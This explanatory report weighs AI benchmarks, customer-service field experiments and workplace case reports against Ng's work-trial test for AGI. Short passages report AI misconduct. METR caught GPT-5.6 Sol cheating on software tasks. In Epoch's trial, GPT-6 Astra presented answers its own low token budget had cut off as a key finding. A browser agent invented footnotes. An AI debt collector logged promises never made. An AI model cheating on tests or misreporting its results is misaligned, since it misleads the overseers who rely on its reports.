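METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

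The method works only if longer tasks are harder, and the Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true in RLI. When it grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

If a model succeeds on 16% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, and its success rate barely falls as projects get longer (β = 0.1), the formula gives it a time horizon of about three thousandths of a second. That number is meaningless, because the same model would have completed work that took people many hours.

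Task length probably predicts difficulty better in software because the tasks draw on similar skills, so a longer task mostly means more steps and more chances to make a mistake. RLI mixes very different skills. A professional can transcribe music or playtest a fast video game quickly, yet an AI may fail at either, while an AI can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length might still predict difficulty within each field, but RLI has only about ten projects per field, too few to tell.

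Ng's requirement that the work last several days is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. An AI might easily complete three days of data analysis but fail at a twenty-minute task that requires hearing a wrong note.

### Using a computer

Other benchmarks test whether an agent can operate ordinary software, a prerequisite for the work in Ng's test. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only those that work without internet access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same measure, but 44.3% on the main leaderboard, which requires a task to be fully correct. Anthropic reports a partial-credit score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1.

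On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%.

Agents' Last Exam has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, find out why a payment system is failing or turn a company's annual report into structured data. A program then checks the work against a hidden answer, without a human or AI judge. In November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed and an average score of 77.4% counting partial credit. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42.6%. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which matches neither of the model's leaderboard scores. The difference is probably due to a different version of the benchmark or a different way of scoring.

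The stricter score is the relevant one for a work trial, because when an agent does three quarters of a task correctly, someone still has to find and fix the rest, which can take longer than doing the work from scratch. The leaderboard ranks only AI systems, so it can't show whether a professional would have completed 45% of the tasks or 95%.

### Do developers tune their models to benchmarks?

OpenAI's results on ExploitBench give some support to Ng's complaint that AI teams tune their models to fixed test sets. The benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Because models might have been trained on the old vulnerabilities, OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities at most three months old.

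| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so prior exposure need not account for the whole drop. If it accounts for much of the drop, the original scores greatly exaggerated both models' abilities. They also understated the progress between the models, since Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. A contaminated benchmark can therefore make a real improvement look small, which is a problem for Ng's critics as well as for the companies.

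GPQA, one of the benchmarks Ng names, is now of little use for comparing the leading models. In OpenAI's September comparison, six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on its hardest subset. Five of them also had AutomationBench scores, which ranged from 17.4% to 41.4%.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI developers sometimes train a model for a specific benchmark, which they compare to teaching a student to the SAT. They also point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. A high score can therefore be a poor guide to real work even if nobody trained the model for the benchmark. Models can also cheat during the test. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

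The usual defense is to keep the tasks private. RLI's developers published ten projects and kept 230 secret. Scale Labs says all official scores are based on the private projects, but every score on its leaderboard corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, so the public ten seem to count too. They could add at most about four percentage points, which would have mattered when the record was 2.5% but makes little difference at 41.3%. Agents' Last Exam goes further by releasing a new public set about every six months, retiring old tasks and keeping others private.

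Secrecy stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still prepare for the type of task. RLI's creators paid an average of $41 for each sample of freelance work. At that price, 10,000 similar projects would cost about $410,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. Fable 5.2 also set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so its improvement isn't limited to RLI. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

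Keeping tasks private also makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check. In its review *Remote Labor Index*, the research group Epoch AI gives that benchmark the verdict "Not enough info." Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in one round of reviews, Epoch lacked the information to judge four benchmarks, found three others flawed and verified one. A Turing-AGI Test could publish each trial after everyone has finished it, which would let outsiders check the work without helping the developers being tested.

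Ng's other complaint, that fixed test sets cover too little, has better evidence. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task covered by five or more test questions. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and much worse among healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89. Many of the missing occupations involve physical work, which Ng's test would also leave out, but a judge could already set trials in many of the others.

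### What these benchmarks leave out of Ng's test

The benchmarks share some features with Ng's proposal, but they omit most of what happens between an employee's first day and the finished work.

| Benchmark | Training and feedback | Live people | Length of the work | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | No training; feedback from an AI critic since July 2026 | No | Median of 11.5 hours for people; up to 24 hours for AI | 230 of 240 private |
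| GDPval | No | No | Usually hours for people | Some public, most private |
| OSWorld 2.0 | No | No | About 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra | Fixed set |
| Agents' Last Exam | No | No | About 77 minutes a task for Gemini 4 Carbon | Regular new tasks; some held back |

RLI comes closest to Ng's test in length, since a typical project would take a person more than one normal working day. But the agent works alone throughout, and nothing it learns on one project helps it with the next. In Ng's call center example, the judge could see whether the AI handled the hundredth call better than the first.

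The critic in the newer RLI harness is also a poor replacement for a supervisor. It can flag a video that is shorter than the brief requires, but it can't supply facts the brief omits, such as that the client hates green or that the last three advertisements used the same joke. A human supervisor would know these things, and much of on-the-job training consists of passing them on.

Some researchers have begun to test learning separately. ByteDance's EdgeBench uses tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at first, then measures how quickly each improves. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that the learning speed of successive agents has doubled every three months. If this carries over to ordinary jobs, adding a training period to RLI might raise the newest models' scores considerably. The training would presumably help a second freelancer too, so it might not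 bring AI any closer to the human standard.

None of the benchmarks in the table requires the AI to deal with another person. RLI excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking with the client, and each of its briefs contains everything needed to finish the job. Real clients often leave out something important, and a good freelancer notices and asks. An agent could pass all 240 RLI projects without having to notice a gap or ask about it.

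## AI and people doing the same customer service work

Companies have used AI to talk to customers for years, and a few have randomly assigned customers to AI or to people. These experiments come closer to Ng's call center example than any benchmark does, because the customers were real and the human baseline came from employees doing their usual job for their usual pay. But the companies chose the jobs, and no experiment included a training period in which a judge could watch the AI improve.

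### Interviewing job applicants

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 40,103 job applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose either. The economists Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report the results in *Voice AI in Firms*.

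A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as shift work, career goals and past jobs. Both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer a job.

Applicants assigned to the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, against 8.70% for those assigned to people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, so the AI did at least as well as people on this measure, even with no non-inferiority margin. That interval is a little too narrow, because a core group of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications. However, most recruiters each made more offers to applicants the AI had interviewed. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to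 start a job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. All these figures include the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose calls had technical trouble. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower quality.

The quality of the hires is better evidence of good interviewing than the number of offers, since an interviewer that made every applicant look good would also produce more offers. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be in the job after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls the productivity result narrower than the others and notes that the evidence comes from one recruitment firm and mostly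 entry-level jobs.

The assessment has a weakness that a work trial should avoid. Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed, and in the human group each recruiter assessed their own interviews. Someone who has just spent fifteen minutes with a weak applicant may judge that person more harshly than someone who only reads the transcript. Recruiters did score the AI's interviewees higher, mainly by giving fewer low scores and more medium ones. If recruiters had also assessed one another's interviews, the researchers could have measured how much of the AI's advantage came from recruiters judging their own interviewees more harshly.

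Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result mainly to consistency. The AI covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews met their standard for being comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. The difference is small, but lapses add up when dozens of recruiters repeat the same interview thousands of times. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs that involve many similar conversations. After the study, he became an unpaid adviser to PSG.

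The AI did only part of a recruiter's job. It asked the questions, and people still made the decisions. Under Ng's rules, it would have had to do both.

### Collecting debts

AI did much worse at a Chinese online lender, according to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The lender used both people and AI to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. Both told borrowers what they owed, warned them about the consequences and tried to get them to promise to pay.

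Each month, the company randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who were late for the second time. People called half of these borrowers throughout. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then people took over. By day 5, the AI had collected 24% less than people had, a gap of 12 percentage points in the share of the overdue amount collected. The gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then hardly changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

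A company rule allowed a second comparison. The AI kept nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42), while people took over larger ones by day 6. The AI's results on debts just below the limit were 9 points behind people's results on debts just above it after a month, and 5 points behind after a year. The gap may have narrowed partly because the AI kept phoning almost twice a day long after people had mostly stopped.

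The AI did worse than even inexperienced people. Callers who had worked there for up to four months collected 1.1 points less on the first day of calling than their senior colleagues, while the AI collected about 9 points less than people overall.

The AI and the human callers did slightly different jobs. People made 29% more calls on that first day, and Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI's longer gaps between calls explain 1.7 points of its shortfall. Human callers could accept a promise to pay by the end of the following day, while the AI could only accept one for the same day. Human callers also earned more when they collected more. Until April 2022, they were more likely than the AI to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts," usually parents or colleagues. After the company stopped both from making these calls in the first days, the AI was still 9.4 points behind on day 4.

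### Why the results differed

One obvious explanation is that the interviewing AI was much better. It used a large language model and could respond to what each applicant said. The debt-collecting AI, whose calls date from 2021 and 2022, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that was easy to recognize as synthetic. It ended the call if a reply fit none of the categories. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, and calls by humans lasted about 31 seconds longer after adjusting for the time of day.

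The jobs also differ in how much people want to cooperate. A job applicant has good reason to answer the interviewer's questions, while a borrower is being asked to give up money. Choi and colleagues suspect that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Borrowers who promised a human caller that they would pay were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised the AI. This is only suggestive, because the borrowers who make promises to an AI may differ from those who make them to a human. About 16 in every 100 promises the AI recorded hadn't been made, but these errors were too few to account for the gap.

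If scripts were the problem, a modern voice model should collect far more, but if borrowers care whether a person is asking, better conversation will help only to a limited extent. Neither paper can show which explanation is right, because the technology and the task changed together. An experiment that Wu and Zhu (2026) registered in July could help. According to the registration, *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, they plan to compare AI with human workers on tasks that need factual accuracy, tasks that need persuasion to close a sale, and combinations of the two.

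### Alibaba's customer service agent

An experiment at Alibaba is closer to Ng's example because the AI dealt with customers' problems, though by text. In August 2024, the company gave 302 randomly chosen workers on Taobao, its online marketplace, an AI agent that handled some of their chats under their supervision, while another 345 workers handled all their own chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 680,676 chats.

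Alibaba let the AI attempt only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. On these, workers with the AI finished 16.8% faster than workers without it, and their customers were about as likely to return with the same problem within a week. But those customers rated the service 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

The average doesn't show the large differences between chats the AI finished and chats a person had to take over. Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled from start to finish.

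| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software called in a person for a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software called in a person for an upset customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
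| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Perhaps 3 points lower | 0.52 lower |

In the top row, the AI looks roughly as good as people at solving problems, but the comparison favors it. Its side includes only chats in which nothing went wrong enough for a person to step in, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. They matched these to human-handled chats by type of problem and 11 other characteristics, but couldn't identify the human-handled chats in which the AI would have failed. Even with this advantage, the AI got much lower ratings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how it communicated. The AI was allowed to try 5.8% of chats and finished only 35% of those, which would be about 2% of all chats if the same proportion held across the service.

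When people took over chats with upset customers from the AI, they got worse results than people who had handled similar chats from the beginning. They sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, apparently because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. Some of these customers would have been angry whoever served them, so the AI may not be responsible for the whole difference. But in the debt collection experiment, four days of AI calls also made borrowers slightly less likely to pay the people who called next. A judge who hands the AI's failures to a human colleague should therefore count the colleague's extra work and any lost customers against the AI.

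The experiment freed the workers to pay more attention to their other chats, which became slightly faster and earned slightly higher ratings. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. The experiment tested a 2024 system, and a current model would probably need less help.

### Why studies of AI assistants don't answer Ng's question

Most experiments in customer service have tested AI that advises a human worker. In the best known, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of support workers, AI advice raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another Alibaba experiment, from early 2024, in which 2,895 of 5,940 newer workers received an AI assistant.

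These studies compare workers with and without an AI, and no customer is served by the AI alone. If software that finds the right help page raises a worker's output from 2 resolved problems an hour to 2.3, that is a 15% gain, even though the software couldn't handle a call by itself. But an AI as good as a highly experienced worker might hardly help that worker, because its advice would mostly repeat what the worker already knew.

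The gain also depends on who gets the help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts the support study, in which the assistant helped novices work more like top performers, with a telemarketing experiment in which skilled salespeople benefited most. The support result suggests that the AI had learned some of what good workers do. The company would have had to let it answer customers by itself to find out whether it could replace them.

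### Simulated customers

Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents, makes the best-known benchmarks for them, the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets a company's rules and the tools to change orders, flights or accounts. At the end, a program compares the company's database with what it should contain, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

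The voice version, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), simulates callers with accents, background noise and bad connections, who interrupt the agent or say "hold on" to someone else. In one call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, the caller interrupted to answer a question and the agent said nothing for five seconds. The three voice models completed 26 to 38% of the 278 retail, air travel and telecoms tasks under these conditions, while GPT-5 completed 85% by text. With clear American speech and no interruptions, the voice models completed 31 to 51%.

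Many calls failed near the start. Sierra explains in its article *τ³-Bench* that when an agent misheard a name or email address, it couldn't confirm the customer's identity, so every later step that required this confirmation failed too. A human operator who misheard a letter would probably ask again or find another way to check.

Voice models have improved quickly. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. In November, the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, listed Phonic 1 at 79.9%, a version of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with Sierra's. Apparently the same Grok model scored 67% in Sierra's test and 52.1% in Artificial Analysis' own, so differences in setup can matter about as much as several months of progress.

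A harder test uses a fictional bank whose rules fill 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra reports that the best model completed about 25% of the tasks when the test came out, and only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Finding the rules was therefore only part of the difficulty. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. These agents worked by text, so bad phone lines can't explain the failures.

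Sierra compares voice models with text models but gives no score for people, so 51% could be far below an experienced bank employee's score or close to it. Some failures may be due to faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a guide to the original airline test, reports that 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory rules. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. A human baseline would have exposed such errors early, because competent people would have kept failing the same tasks.

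The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones in some ways. They read a transcript of what the agent says, so they never mishear it. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* says that in the newer version of the voice test, testers discard and rerun a call if the simulated caller contradicts its instructions. Real callers often contradict themselves, and an operator has to work out what they want.

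Artificial Analysis also has people call voice models with simple requests, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. Each person makes the same request to two models whose names are hidden, then says which they preferred. On its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest success rate, completing 94.7% of the tasks that required it to take an action. Callers gave the highest rating to a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, though it completed only 74.6% of those tasks. Its rating was 138 points above Grok's, which under the usual formula for such ratings means that people would prefer it to Grok about 69% of the time.

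The preferences also cover calls in which customers only asked for information, so the two measures don't describe exactly the same conversations. Still, a judge who relied on customer ratings could pass the more pleasant operator instead of the one that made the booking. The reverse happened at Taobao, where customers gave the AI low ratings even when they had no more need to come back than other customers did.

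### What companies have claimed

Some of the best-known claims about AI in customer service come from companies that published no experiment to support them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, with equal customer satisfaction and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. In the announcement, Klarna didn't say whether the AI and the people had received equally difficult questions. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the AI but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

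In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August, the bank apologized and said the workers could stay, saying that it had not properly considered everything the business needed.

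Salesforce made a much larger claim. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many conversations. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the workers to other jobs. The company sells the AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to present them as a success.

Staff cuts show that a company thinks it needs fewer people, which is some evidence that the AI is useful. They don't show that the AI works as well as the people who left, and Siemiatkowski says that Klarna's service got worse. The reversals don't prove that AI can't do the job either, since the Australian bank's mistake was about how many workers it needed. In all of these cases, AI took over part of the work and people kept the rest, which falls short of the complete displacement of call center operators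 that Ng predicted at Davos.

### Resolved calls and easy calls

Vendors often report containment, the share of contacts that never reach a human worker. In Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, one vendor claims a rate above 97% for voice AI agents and says this matches top human agents. But a caller who hangs up in frustration also counts as contained. If someone calls the bot three times before it solves the problem, the company can count three contained calls, though two failed.

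Repeat contacts are a better measure, but they also need a comparison with human staff. People handled nearly all of Taobao's chats, and 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. An AI with the same repeat rate might seem poor when judged alone but be as good as the staff. Counting repeats also misses customers who give up, because they stop calling just as satisfied customers do. A work trial could avoid this by using actors as customers, who would know whether they got their refund, or by checking the accounts, as τ-bench does.

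Sending the AI the easy cases can distort the comparison even if the company measures resolution perfectly. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 daily calls are easy and 400 are hard. People resolve 95% of the easy calls and 60% of the hard ones, or 81% overall. The company then gives the easy calls to an AI that resolves 90% of them. Its report will show the AI at 90% and the people at 60%, although the people were better at the calls the AI now takes. Overall resolution falls to 78%.

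The same thing can happen when an AI improves. As the Chinese lender upgraded its AI debt collector, the AI collected 3 points more by day 5, but the people who took over on day 6 collected about 2 points less that day. The better AI had already collected from some of the easier borrowers, so the cases left for people were harder. The gain in total collections by the end of day 6 was too small to distinguish from chance.

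Companies have good reasons to send easy calls to AI, so a work trial needs to assign calls to AI or people at random. Calls the AI passes to a person should also count in its results. Alibaba's AI finished 35% of the chats it started, and a report covering only those would have left out every chat in which it needed help.

### Telling callers that they are talking to an AI

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI can greatly reduce its sales. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which an AI phoned borrowers with an attractive offer to renew their loans. The AI sold as many renewals as proficient human callers when it didn't disclose that it was an AI. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut its success rate by 80%, and customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

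PSG's applicants reacted far less to learning that they were talking to an AI. The AI told all of them at the start, and only 5% ended the interview for that reason. Applicants were about as likely to recommend the firm after an AI interview as after a human one, though they found the conversation less natural. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people.

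When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. That figure probably overstates their enthusiasm, because the AI called anyone who took too long to decide, explained how it worked, and then asked them to choose. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Some may have expected an easier interview, or wanted one sooner, since the AI was always available.

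People may have become more used to AI between 2019 and 2025, but applicants also had more reason to stay on the line, since hanging up could lose them a chance at a job, while a borrower loses nothing by turning down a sales call. PSG's AI also told applicants that a human recruiter would make the decision, which may have reassured them. A University of Cologne trial, registered as *Justification for AI Use* (2025), was designed to test whether the wording matters by changing how an AI introduces itself on fully automated service calls.

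These reactions create a problem for Ng's test. The 2019 AI could have matched skilled people on it or failed badly depending on one sentence at the start of the call, with no change in its abilities. An employer should count the failure, because the sales are lost whatever the reason. But the result would be poor evidence about the AI's intelligence, since a person whom customers distrusted for some irrelevant reason would also sell less. A judge interested in AGI would do better to choose work where customers want help and have little reason to refuse it.

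Giving every caller the same neutral warning, that the operator may be a person or an AI, could also affect the result. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people can no longer tell the difference on the phone, they may assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with all of them. Human callers would then do worse, and AI could match them without improving.

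## Case reports of AI doing real jobs inside organizations

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI models could do its employees' work. It judged the results by the standard it applies to staff, much as the judge in Ng's test would. No model has met that standard so far. Engineers at Anthropic and GitHub have reported AI finishing software projects that would once have taken a team a year. People supervised those projects closely, and the engineers could check the work in ways that Epoch's tasks mostly didn't allow.

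### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues gave six leading models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and designing research projects. Mantell and Stewart add that each model got about as much context as a new hire would, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

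The score is the percentage of items a model's work satisfied on the rubric Epoch would use for an employee. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned that 65% disproportionately on the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

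GPT-6 Astra made its worst reported mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusions could have published a false result.

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when it had to design a graph. It had many examples of Epoch's style but apparently hadn't learned from them how much to leave out, and it crammed in so much information that readers would have struggled to follow the graph. An Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple one.

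Epoch's test differs from Ng's in two ways that probably hurt the AI. It had no training period, and nobody told the models what they were doing wrong. In a work trial, a supervisor could have pointed out the token budget on the first day and watched whether the AI checked it on the second. Epoch also judged the models' work by its own standard for finished work, which a new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask might also fail to meet.

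Eleven tasks are too few to show how much of Epoch's work AI could do. If Epoch had drawn them at random and a model had failed every one, that model might still be able to do up to 24% of the organization's tasks, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/11)).

Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. More importantly, if Epoch keeps removing the tasks AI masters, the remaining ones will make AI look bad at the job no matter how much of it AI has taken over.

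Hong repeated the test in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is consistent with Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because an Epoch employee often has to work out things that a freelance brief would spell out.

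### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

The October test grew out of a smaller one. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho picked three of his own tasks that he expected to be fairly hard for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the results and his forecasts.

| Task | What went wrong | Chance of AI success by end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
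|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | Wrong predictions, missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data | Unsupported claims, inaccuracies, stilted prose | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Put a finished article on two websites | Invented footnotes, very slow copying | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than 40 parameters, and Ho guessed that rebuilding its website would take a person several days. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could consult the research paper and the original site. It quickly produced a working page with attractive graphs, but many of the page's predictions were far from the official model's.

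Of the three tasks, only the article included anything like the feedback in Ng's test. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch. An editor will usually spend that much time on a new employee's draft because the next article should need fewer corrections. Ho tried only one article, so he couldn't see whether Claude would improve too.

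Publishing an article takes Ho about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. Claude, working in a web browser, struggled to copy the text from a Google document. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have stopped it, but an employer who has to watch every click saves very little time.

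Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. For example, if AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The judge in a work trial would therefore have to update the job regularly, or the AI might match people at work they had already stopped doing.

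### Long software projects

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused these problems. Claude translated the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, which Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) would have taken a small team a full year.

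Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert common patterns of code, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. He then tried the process on 3 of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. When he started on the rest, the copies of Claude began interfering with one another's unfinished work after about two minutes. He had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible, then ran 64 copies at once.

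One copy of Claude translated each file and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. At its peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. Further rounds fixed the compilation errors, then the failures in Bun's test suite. The suite makes about a million checks of the program's behavior. It is written in a third language, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions.

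He spent most of the 11 days monitoring all this. When he found a bug, he usually changed the process that had produced it and let Claude fix the code. No one could have read a million new lines in that time, so his confidence in the result depends heavily on the tests and on Claude's reviews of its own work.

Sumner has an interest in the outcome, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But Anthropic also had something to lose, because Claude Code runs on Bun. Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release, which supports Sumner's account.

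GitHub used AI to help move the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite on this scale wasn't practical before AI agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and that GitHub kept releasing updates during that time.

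Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The headlines left out much of the human work. A team supported the engineer, and people reviewed the code, which arrived in 128 batches, about nine a week, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. At that pace, automated tests must have done much of the checking here too. GitHub took about nine times as long as Sumner, probably in part because it replaced the old software piece by piece and had to keep the old and new code working together.

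An AI also worked for 19 days without human intervention on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, at a cost of $2,600, according to the 26 June issue of Epoch's newsletter. The best model in June solved 56% of the benchmark's tasks, so a company that left an AI alone for 19 days would be taking a considerable risk of getting nothing usable, and Sumner's monitoring looks like a sensible precaution.

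### AI agents in OpenAI's research

According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra at its launch as the automated research intern he had been waiting for. The newsletter's writers had early access to the model and concluded that it could work as an AI engineer. It labeled data, helped train models, watched experiments for problems and restarted them, and often managed 20 to 50 other agents at once. The writers say OpenAI already uses GPT-6 for this kind of work, but they don't say how much of it staff check or redo. In the 8 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, Stewart says OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply, which suggests that its staff find the agents useful but not that the agents can work alone.

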